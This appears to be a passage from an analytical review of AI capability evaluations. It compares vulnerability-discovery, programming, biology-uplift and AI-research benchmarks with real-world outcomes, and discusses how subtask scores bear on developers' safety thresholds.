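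A benchmark's list of flaws also depends on who compiled it. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), AISLE's benchmark, collects 95 flaws that AISLE's own system discovered, so it contains none that the system missed. The scanner used in the test has a similar design to that system. It can search the full repository, but it also receives the names of one to seven files to examine, including the main flawed one. With that help, the best of ten inexpensive models found 65 of the 95 flaws in four passes. The researchers acknowledge that naming the files is a large hint, and they don't count reports as false just because they match no listed flaw.

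*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system detected 64 of 66 known flaws, a recall of 97%. The system also produced 510 working demonstrations of attacks on 50 widely used systems, and the researchers selected 100 findings for manual review. This second test is much closer to the whole task, but it has no recall figure because there was no list of flaws to score against.

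*SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) rates systems by precision because people can check every report a system makes but can't count the flaws it missed. This is sensible for real software, but precision alone favours a system that reports only the findings most likely to be correct. Codex's high precision on real projects came partly from reporting so little.

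### Predicting inputs in SWE-Test

Shi, Lin and colleagues tried to avoid lists of flaws. Their benchmark uses branches, the points where a program takes one path or another depending on a condition. They ran a fuzzer on 16 programs and recorded when an input reached a branch no earlier input had reached. The agent receives the source code and one of these branches, and must produce an input that reaches it. Every task has a solution, because the fuzzer found one, and a computer can check the answer by running the program.

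The 60 tasks come in two versions. One gives the agent only the code, while the other also lets it test an input and learn roughly how close it came. Seven models run in Claude Code averaged 19.3% without this feedback and 36.4% with it. The best model, Qwen3.8-Max, scored 50.0% and 55.0%, respectively.

The grading also separates the stages of a failure. With feedback, the agents reached the function containing the branch in 75.2% of attempts, and 48.4% of those attempts also satisfied the branch's condition:

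$$0.752 \times 0.484 \approx 0.364.$$

This is useful for diagnosis, and the benchmark never penalises an agent for finding a flaw that isn't on a list. But reading the score as a measure of vulnerability discovery creates a new scope mismatch. The tester chooses the branch, so the agent doesn't have to decide which code to examine. The agent also never has to recognise a flaw, because most branches are harmless. And a real search lacks the benchmark's feedback, since nobody can measure the distance to an undiscovered flaw.

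Shi, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that reaching a branch is a proxy for finding flaws. They cite a 16-year-old flaw that an AI agent found in FFmpeg. Fuzzers had run the flawed line more than five million times without detecting the flaw.

A third version of the test gives the agent no target. The agent starts with the inputs that a fuzzer collected over 72 hours and has 12 hours to reach as much new code as it can. That amount is its score, and the researchers count confirmed bugs separately.

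| Model | Score for new code | Confirmed bugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 0.31 | 7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.30 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.28 | 2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.25 | 0 |

The score ranked the five models almost in order of how many bugs they found, but it did not reliably predict which programs they would find bugs in. On the database program SQLite, all five models scored at least 0.57, but only GLM-5.2 found any bugs. On QuickJS, which runs JavaScript, scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.49, and four of the five models found bugs.

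### Flaws in the training data

A published flaw, or its fix, may appear in a model's training data. This contamination can make a benchmark measure recall instead of search. Using a full repository does little to prevent this, because a model that has memorized the flaw can locate it without searching.

To check whether a model is relying on memory, researchers usually compare its results on flaws published before and after its training data ends. On CyberGym, GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% and 12.5%. Shi, Rheem and colleagues found almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.2's score fell from 21.7% on older flaws to 13.0% on newer ones. Both groups concluded that memory had no significant effect.

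This evidence makes a large effect unlikely for the Claude models but leaves more doubt about the others. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 8 of 142 tasks (5.6%), so its true rate on newer flaws could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%. The comparisons also don't cover later models, which may have trained on CyberGym itself because it has been public since June 2025.

VulnGym uses only advisories from November 2025 to April 2026 to reduce the risk that models saw the flaws during training. Li, Jiang and colleagues drew 34 of VulContextBench's 111 cases from 2026 for the same reason. But this works only until developers train models on newer data. SWE-Test should last longer, because the inputs that solve its tasks are not public.

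### Harnesses and rankings

Changing the harness can also change how models rank. Shi, Lin and colleagues ran several models on the same tasks, with feedback, in more than one harness.

| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 | Developer's own harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% | not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% | 16.7% |
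| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |

GLM-5.2 leads in Claude Code, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores twice as high as GLM-5.2 in Terminus 2. The amount of reasoning also affects scores. GLM-5.1 scored 25.0% at its lowest reasoning setting and 38.3% at its highest, which would put it ahead of DeepSeek and Kimi at their default settings.

VulnGym shows similar reversals, though each involves just a few advisories. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 7 of 31 advisories using OpenHands and 3 using Claude Code, while GLM-5.2 found 2 using OpenHands and 4 using Claude Code.

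Spending limits can also change how models rank. In the test by Shi, Rheem and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.4% with a limit of $1 per task, the lowest of four models. It scored 19.2% with a $10 limit. With no limit, it scored 34.1%, higher than any other model scored with $10. Opus was expensive per token, so a low limit stopped many of its runs early.

Harnesses with similar scores may find different flaws. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four harnesses on CyberGym and got similar success rates from each. Together, the four solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone.

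Published comparisons often mix results obtained under different conditions. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) ranks models on CyberGym using the developers' own figures for closed models and a common Claude Code set-up for open ones. A gap between a closed and an open model could therefore come from the models, the harnesses or the budgets.

A better model doesn't always help. GPT-5.4 did not substantially raise the recall of IRIS or the other research tools that Li, Jiang and colleagues tested, apparently because the tools' design limited what the model could find.

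### Harder tests since June 2026

In June, the closest thing Epoch AI could find to an unsaturated vulnerability-discovery benchmark was a private Anthropic test on OSS-Fuzz projects. In this test, a model must find a flaw and then exploit it as far as it can. Mythos 5 caused at least a crash in 80% of attempts, compared with 76.7% for Mythos Preview and 61.5% for Opus 4.8.

Harder public tests now exist, but most still narrow the search for the agent. For example, the Vulnerability Localization Benchmark by Priyanshu and colleagues gives agents the type of weakness to look for. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tests agents on proposed changes to a program, so the agents know where to start.

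CyberGym-E2E, published in the same month as Epoch AI's review, comes closest to unguided discovery. Under its stated rules, the agent receives no hint about the flaw, but one passage in the paper describes successful agents as starting from a vulnerability description, which leaves some doubt about what they received. The benchmark also covers only memory errors in C and C++, where a crash can confirm a find. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored well below the maximum, especially on the listed flaws, but both are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Without scores for those newer models, it is unclear how much room for improvement remains.

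## The same gap in programming, laboratory biology and research

Programming benchmarks also began with single functions and later moved to whole repositories. Developers often quote scores on the later benchmarks as if they measured how much of a programmer's work AI can do. METR has compared some of those scores with the decisions of people who maintain the software. One detailed study in laboratory biology and one in AI research allow similar comparisons.

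### From functions to repositories

HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, measures how well a model writes short Python functions that don't depend on one another. Each prompt describes what one function should do, and a computer runs the model's answer against a set of tests.

ClassEval followed in 2023 and tests a larger unit, the class, which is a group of functions (called methods) that work on the same data. A class for a bank account might have one method for deposits and another for withdrawals. *Evaluation of the Programming Skills of Large Language Models* (2024) describes ClassEval as 100 classes with 412 methods, many of which rely on one another. The tester still does the design work, because the model receives a skeleton of each class and a detailed specification of every method, according to *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation*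 (2025).

*OpenClassGen* (2025) reports that models did much worse on ClassEval than on function-level benchmarks. Some of that drop arises because a class is correct only if all its methods are. A model that writes 90% of methods correctly would complete only about 65% of classes with four methods, if its mistakes were independent. The stronger models did better writing the whole class at once, while the weaker ones did better building it in pieces.

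Artificial exercises can also be easier than real code of the same kind. *OpenClassGen* cites a study in which models were correct 84% to 89% of the time on synthetic benchmarks but 25% to 34% on real-world code. The models did about as well on repositories they hadn't seen in training as on those they had, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the difference.

SWE-bench, also from 2023, uses problems reported in real open-source projects. As Epoch AI explains, the model receives the codebase from before the fix and the text of the report (the "issue"), and has to write a patch. One set of tests fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. A second set, which already passes on the old code, checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 issues that people checked for fairness.

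In SWE-bench, the model has to find which file to change. But somebody has already noticed the problem and described it, and the model's job ends when the tests pass. In a real project, a maintainer then reads the proposed change (a pull request) and decides whether to merge it into the main codebase.

### Test results and maintainers' decisions

METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to make that decision for 296 AI-written patches. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 issues. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

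The models had passed the tests on about 56% of the issues on average, and METR's figures imply that the maintainers would have merged about 21%. Part of this gap comes from inconsistency among maintainers. METR also showed them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had really merged, and they accepted only 68%. To allow for this, METR divided the models' merge rate by the human one:

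$$\frac{21\%}{0.68} \approx 31\%.$$

After this adjustment, METR puts the average gap between the tests and the maintainers at 24 percentage points. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept bad ones. It also relies on only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. That would put the adjusted merge rate between 26% and 39%, still far below 56%.

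The maintainers judged the same patches that the tests had graded, so differences in search or supplied information can't explain the gap. Some rejected patches didn't solve the problem, or broke other code that the tests didn't cover. Others worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR checked for this by having maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue.

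Test scores also tracked improvement unevenly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 51 patches that passed the tests and Claude Opus 4 produced 60, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly rose. On many issues where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 passed them with poor code. Sonnet 4.5 produced only three more passing patches than Opus 4, and most of its improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 produced 61, about the same as the two newer Claude models, but its code was substantially worse. Across all five models, the merge rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score. METR considers this weak evidence because the result changes with the choice of models.

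METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a maintainer objects. METR also expects better prompting would solve many of the quality problems. The study favored the models in one way, because METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests even though projects normally require tests.

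An earlier and much smaller study did count missing tests. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 patches, 4 of which had passed. They judged none ready to merge, and each had at least three of the five kinds of fault they looked for, such as missing documentation. With only four passing patches, the true merge rate for such patches could still be as high as about 50%, so the estimated repair time is more informative. Those four needed an estimated 26 more minutes of work on average, about a third of the time a maintainer took to do an average issue from scratch, so the model had done useful work that a person would still have had to finish.

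### Newer models and finished software

Several stronger models have come out since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR hasn't repeated the comparison with them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark meant to build the maintainers' standards into the grading. The benchmark comes from Cognition, which sells a programming agent. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and listed the faults that would make them refuse a patch. A patch with any such fault scores zero, and other patches earn points for quality.

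In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures imply a score of about 87% on the easiest 50. The 13.4% is a minimum for the share of patches with no disqualifying fault, not a merge rate, because patches with such a fault earn nothing and no patch can earn more than full marks.

One task asked for a new function that prints warnings and for every warning in the program to use it. Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was exactly right, so a test of the output would pass. But a maintainer would object to the patch, because if a developer later changed where the function sends its text, the first line of the warning would go to a different place from the rest. The task was otherwise simple, so the failure had little to do with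 the amount of code the model had to search.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revised version that still combines hidden tests with the maintainers' criteria. For some of the original criteria, another language model judges the code. The grading is therefore closer to a maintainer's review than SWE-bench's tests are, but it is still a substitute for one.

Even a merged change may need a fix later. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five AI agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Agents also wrote most of the fixes themselves. People may give agents different kinds of work than they do themselves, so the difference in odds doesn't necessarily reflect a difference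 in skill.

Work can also pile up at the review stage. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* gives a second-hand account of a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard, who used records from more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. After companies introduced programming agents, they produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The average time to merge a request rose by 49%, and reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often. The rate at which companies completed planned tasks and features didn't change significantly. The agents may still have had some effect on finished work, but a company that counted only lines of code would have greatly overestimated that effect.

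METR found a similar contrast in 2025, when experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks with AI tools than without them. That figure is now out of date. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that many developers now refuse to join a study that might require them to work without AI. Those who still join probably benefit less from the tools than those who refuse, so METR considers its newer data unreliable.

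### Written questions and a laboratory trial

In biology, a model can answer questions about an experiment, but a person usually has to carry it out. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) contains 279 written questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives one developer's results on the questions that need no images and puts human experts' accuracy on those questions at 21.1%.

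*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models outscored experts on tests of this kind by mid-2025. Experts scored about 21%, so a model could outscore them and still get most of the questions wrong. Developers use such scores when assessing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the scores don't show whether a beginner could turn the answers into results.

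Hong and colleagues tested this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The researchers chose the models for their scores on the VCT and similar tests, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

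Five tasks together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with access to the models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) did so.

The trial had too few successes to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Access to the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

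The models seemed to help somewhat more on the separate tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also did slightly better on three of the other four tasks. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more participants with models than without reached the step. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the 22 results aren't independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones.

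After seeing how low the completion rates were, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They designed this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. The results suggest that access probably gave a modest benefit and that a very large one was unlikely.

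The same analysis estimated a gain of 1.32 times for the core sequence, much less than the roughly 2.7 times that comes from multiplying a per-task gain of 1.4 across three tasks (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4). The estimated benefit differed between tasks, and someone who can complete the hardest task can probably complete the others without help. A gain of 1.32 times on the internet group's 6.6% would mean about two more successes per 100 people.

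### The model's errors and the novice's difficulties

The models caused some of the participants' problems. When people asked for help assembling DNA, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than those without, but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. A trained biologist might have caught these mistakes, but would still have had to find the correct answer elsewhere.

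Other problems probably came from the participants' inexperience. The experts who wrote the VCT knew which details mattered and described them in technical language. When a beginner's experiment fails, they have to notice those details, describe them to the model and judge whether the reply makes sense. About 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, even though a photograph could have shown the model something they didn't know how to describe.

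It isn't clear that using the models more would have helped. The heaviest users weren't significantly more successful in cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this comparison. But the estimate was very uncertain, and cell culture wasn't the task in which the models caused the most problems. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show hand movements that are hard to describe.

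The trial can't show how much each of these limits mattered, because it included only novices. If trained biologists had used the same models on the same tasks, their results would have shown how much of the models' knowledge the novices failed to use.

The trial was also narrower than a real project. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory, divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Participants never had to combine their results into one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks, and the models they used are now more than a year old. The 5.2% success rate is therefore not an estimate of what a beginner could do with a current model.

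### Research papers graded by the original authors

Developers usually test research ability with problems that a computer can grade, such as training a small model faster. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a larger part of the job. They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The findings weren't public when the experiments began, so the agents couldn't have memorised them or looked them up. The original authors then graded the agents' papers by the conference's standards.

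One paper was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tabular data no longer resemble a model's training data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own usage, and additional computing power for experiments.

The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers had to fix one fault in the harness, and later extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

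The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to the choice of data and experiments, and to conclusions that the evidence didn't support. The agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. In the project on personalities, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5.

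Both agents could also ask a separate AI reviewer to assess their drafts. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex to check whether the harness had caused Opus 4.8's failure. This agent used up its budget in just over two days. It found a more realistic dataset than Opus 4.8 had used, but it also failed to make an original contribution and ran most of its experiments on too small a scale.

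Two cases show that an agent can do the engineering for a research project and still fail at the research, but they are too few to estimate how often this happens. An agent that wrote a publishable paper half the time would fail twice in a row 25% of the time. The reviews and logs are more informative than the two rejections because they show similar mistakes on different questions and with different models.

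The grading also has weaknesses. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Blind review would avoid some of these problems, but it is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results suggested that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

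The agents received their question from people who had already turned it into a paper, so the test was easier than a complete research project, which includes choosing the question. But it may have been harder than some of the work that matters for AI progress. If most of that progress comes from improving measurable results, such as training speed, success at engineering could predict an agent's usefulness better than the two rejections suggest.

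### Causes shared by the fields

Evaluations in every field make the task smaller by supplying information. The issue text in SWE-bench, the expert's wording in a VCT question and the research question in the study by Kirgis and colleagues all replace work that somebody would otherwise have to do. Researchers have measured the effect of removing this help much better in security, where they have run the same models with and without it. None of the main comparisons in the other fields did that.

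Grading matters most in programming and research. A computer can check whether code runs correctly, but not easily whether a maintainer will want to keep the code or whether a finding is worth publishing. In security, a crash can often confirm a memory error. In the biology trial, researchers used laboratory measurements to determine who had succeeded, so disagreement between graders can't explain the low completion rates.

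Chained steps affected the biology trial most directly, because a participant had to complete all three core tasks. In the research projects, a poor early choice of data or method limited the value of everything after it, even when the agents did the later steps competently. A patch for an open-source project must meet all its requirements, though in no particular order, so one serious fault can make the whole patch unacceptable.

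Some causes are specific to one field. False alarms are a much bigger problem in vulnerability discovery because nearly all the code is sound, whereas each SWE-bench task starts from a reported issue that needs fixing. Manual skill and a beginner's ability to use the model's advice mattered only in the biology trial. Only the research agents had to judge whether a finding was original and important enough to publish.

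A change that makes a test more realistic in one field may therefore do little in another. Giving a model the whole repository takes away much of the help it would otherwise get in a vulnerability test. SWE-bench already provides the whole repository, and the gap that METR measured appeared only when maintainers read the patches.

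## What a subtask score can rule in or rule out

A model that can't do a subtask will probably fail any larger task that requires it. Success on the subtask doesn't rule out failure on the whole task, because the model may still fail at another step.

### When failure on a step rules out the whole task

If every successful run has to include a certain step, the whole task can't succeed more often than the step does:

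$$P(\text{whole}) \le P(\text{step}).$$

In ExploitBench, models older than Claude Opus 4.6 made no progress towards controlling memory. An exploit of this kind has to control memory before it can run the attacker's code, so their failure was good evidence that they couldn't write a complete exploit in that harness.

Failure on a subtask rules out success on the whole task only if the step is unavoidable, the testers got the model's best performance, and no tool or person can do the step for the model. Each of these conditions can fail. On AISI's Zero Energy network, a mistake in a router's settings let OpenAI's models skip the break-in at the edge of the network. A model that couldn't do such break-ins at all could have taken the same route.

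GLM-5.2's results on VulnGym show that a test can miss a model's best performance. Ji and colleagues gave the model the point where an attack enters a program and asked it to find where the attack does harm. It found 1 of 43 such places using the OpenHands harness and 13 using Claude Code. A tester who used only OpenHands would have concluded that the model could hardly do this step.

People can also supply what a model lacks. An attacker can buy a stolen password or start from a published description of a flaw, so a model's low score at stealing passwords or finding flaws is weak evidence about what a person could do with its help.

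Even a score of zero in 100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. An attacker with a 3% chance against each of 100 independent targets would have about a 95% chance of breaking into at least one.

Failure on a subtask is usually stronger evidence that a model would fail the whole task if the subtask gave it information it would otherwise have had to find. A model that misses a flaw in a function chosen for it will probably miss it in the full codebase too, unless it needed to see code outside that function.

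These conclusions can also go out of date quickly. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's Cooling Tower attack about a month after Mythos Preview had failed it.

### When success on a step is enough

Success on a step leaves the rest of the task open:

$$P(\text{whole}) = P(\text{step}) \times P(\text{rest} \mid \text{step}).$$

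In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each tested a single skill, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw, but none of 13 newer challenges that required a complete attack. Such an attack might involve exploring a network, exploiting a flaw, mapping what lay behind it and then exploiting another.

The scoring rule may explain part of this gap. Google DeepMind made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Suppose a model succeeds at each of four steps 20% of the time and can't retry a step within an attempt. With 200 attempts, it would almost certainly solve a challenge that tested one of those steps. But it would complete all four steps in a single attempt only 0.16% of the time, so 200 attempts would give it a 27% chance of solving the complete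 attack.

Scoring a model on the best of many attempts suits a developer who wants to rule out a capability, because it gives the model many chances to succeed. The same score would badly mislead a company that wanted to rely on the model, because the company needs to know how often a single attempt works.

Success on a narrow test is enough when the test covers the whole job. A maintainer who has just received a bug report may need only an input that triggers the flaw, which is what agents must produce in CyberGym's main task. The maintainer starts with the same information as the agent, so a high CyberGym score is good evidence that an agent can do this job.

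### Component tests and the cost of an attack

Developers use component tests to argue that a model is safe to release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an "inability argument" that a system can't cause serious harm even if it tries. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies this argument to cyberattacks. The developer identifies ways the model could cause harm, derives smaller proxy tasks from them, and tests the model on those tasks. A low score is evidence that the model lacks the larger capability only if the proxy tasks are steps an attacker couldn't avoid or get help with.

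Google DeepMind reasons similarly about AI research. It tests models on a few research tasks that each take people several hours, and argues that a model that scores low on this narrow selection is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. For biology and chemistry, it calls the knowledge in its multiple-choice tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm.

AISI built its simulated networks because its separate security challenges only test skills in isolation.

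In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) instead consider how much easier a model could make an attack that people carry out. The Google DeepMind team examined more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and attacks on previously unknown flaws. They divided each attack into stages, from exploring the target to achieving the attacker's goal. They used incident records and expert interviews to identify bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or skill from attackers. They then selected 50 challenges to test the skills needed for those stages.

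This approach matters for scope because a model can be dangerous without completing an attack by itself. If one stage accounts for a share *s* of the original cost, and AI makes that stage *k* times cheaper, the remaining cost of the attack is

$$1 - s + \frac{s}{k}$$

of what it was. Making a stage that accounts for 60% of the cost ten times cheaper reduces the total to 46%. Making a stage that accounts for 5% completely free reduces it only to 95%. A model's success rate on a stage can't show which of these cases applies, so the framework needs cost estimates as well. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are subjective.

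Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It succeeded 40% of the time on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. An evaluation that covered only exploitation would have missed the area where the model was strongest.

The focus on cost also complicates Google DeepMind's later conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro was below its cyber threshold. That threshold concerns how much help a model gives attackers, and an attacker could use Gemini for separate steps and connect them without its help. The 0 out of 13 result is good evidence that the model couldn't complete these attacks autonomously, but weaker evidence that it couldn't make them much cheaper for people. Google DeepMind had experts review all the results before reaching its conclusion, but the report doesn't estimate the cost reduction.

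### Acting when a capability can't be ruled out

Some developers take precautions before they have established that a model has a dangerous capability. Under the framework Google DeepMind applied to Gemini 3 Pro, if the evidence can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, the company labels it accordingly and adds safeguards. The framework also has lower "alert thresholds", intended to warn the company before a model reaches the main one. Gemini 3 Pro's 11 single-skill successes put it over the cyber alert threshold, so Google DeepMind kept safeguards in place despite the model's failures on complete attacks.

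OpenAI applied a similar rule to GPT-6 Astra before its release. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

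OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. During that test, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In later assessments led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. After the browser opened a file, one attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

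On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. The last assessments, on a browser and an operating system, are much stronger evidence than the ExploitBench score because Astra had to find the flaws as well as exploit them. But OpenAI gives no success rate for these assessments, and two systems are a small sample of the "many" in its definition of Critical.

The argument for acting early depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that the model has the capability, *H* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth having when

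$$qH > C, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{C}{H}.$$

If the harm from a capability would be 100 times the cost of a safeguard, a probability above 1% that the model has the capability is enough to justify the safeguard. A subtask score can raise the probability above 1% even if it falls far short of establishing the capability. If the developer waits for a test of the whole task, attackers could also get access to the model before the developer knows what it can do.

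These restrictions also have drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. It warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including defenders' attempts to find and repair flaws. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that companies setting cyber thresholds must also weigh their models' benefits to defenders. In the inequality, *C* should include the flaws that defenders fail to repair because of a restriction.

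A rule based on what a developer can't rule out also has no clear stopping point unless the developer says how much doubt is acceptable. Easy component tests make this worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all crossed Google DeepMind's cyber alert threshold, and each time the company decided that the model was below the main threshold. Once nearly every new model crosses an alert threshold, crossing it no longer helps distinguish models. Google DeepMind's harder set of complete attacks was a sensible response.

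### Measuring whether the parts predict the whole

The most direct way to test how well a subtask score predicts success on the whole task is to give the same models each task both in parts and as a whole. VulnGym comes close, testing nine combinations of model and harness on subtasks and whole tasks.

The results published by Ji and colleagues allow a rough comparison of how the nine combinations ranked on each subtask and on the full task. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed. The correlation with the number of advisories found on the full task was about 0 for locating entry points, 0.5 for locating the critical operation, and 0.1 for reconstructing the path between them. The best combination on the full task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenHands, tied for last at locating entry points.

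These figures are too noisy to show that the subtasks have no predictive value. With nine combinations, a correlation would have to be about 0.7 to stand out clearly from chance. There were only 31 advisories, and four combinations found five each. Removing GLM-5.2 in OpenHands, which came last on both measures, would lower the correlation from 0.5 to about 0.3.

Benchmarks don't always include such a comparison. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can operate individual parts of web pages, leaves it to future work.

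Supplying one correct step at a time shows which steps limit success. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, did this for programming agents on three benchmarks of the SWE-bench type. They used the developers' own repairs and tests to extract five kinds of information:

- where to edit the code
- the chain of function calls that leads to the problem
- the functions that the repair uses
- a test that reproduces the problem
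- the existing tests that must still pass

They added one of these five kinds of information to the agent's instructions, told the agent to trust it, and measured how much more often the agent succeeded. Every kind helped. The test that reproduced the problem helped most, while the location of the edit ranked fourth on the two newer benchmarks. That ranking might not hold for vulnerability discovery, where nobody has described a problem in advance.

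With all five kinds of information, the agents succeeded at least 97% of the time. But the gains from single pieces of information didn't add up to the gain from supplying them together. For example, if a task has two independent steps and the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, it completes the task 25% of the time. Supplying either step raises this to 50%, a gain of 25 points. Supplying both raises it to 100%, a gain of 75 points. Testers therefore need to try combinations as well as single steps.

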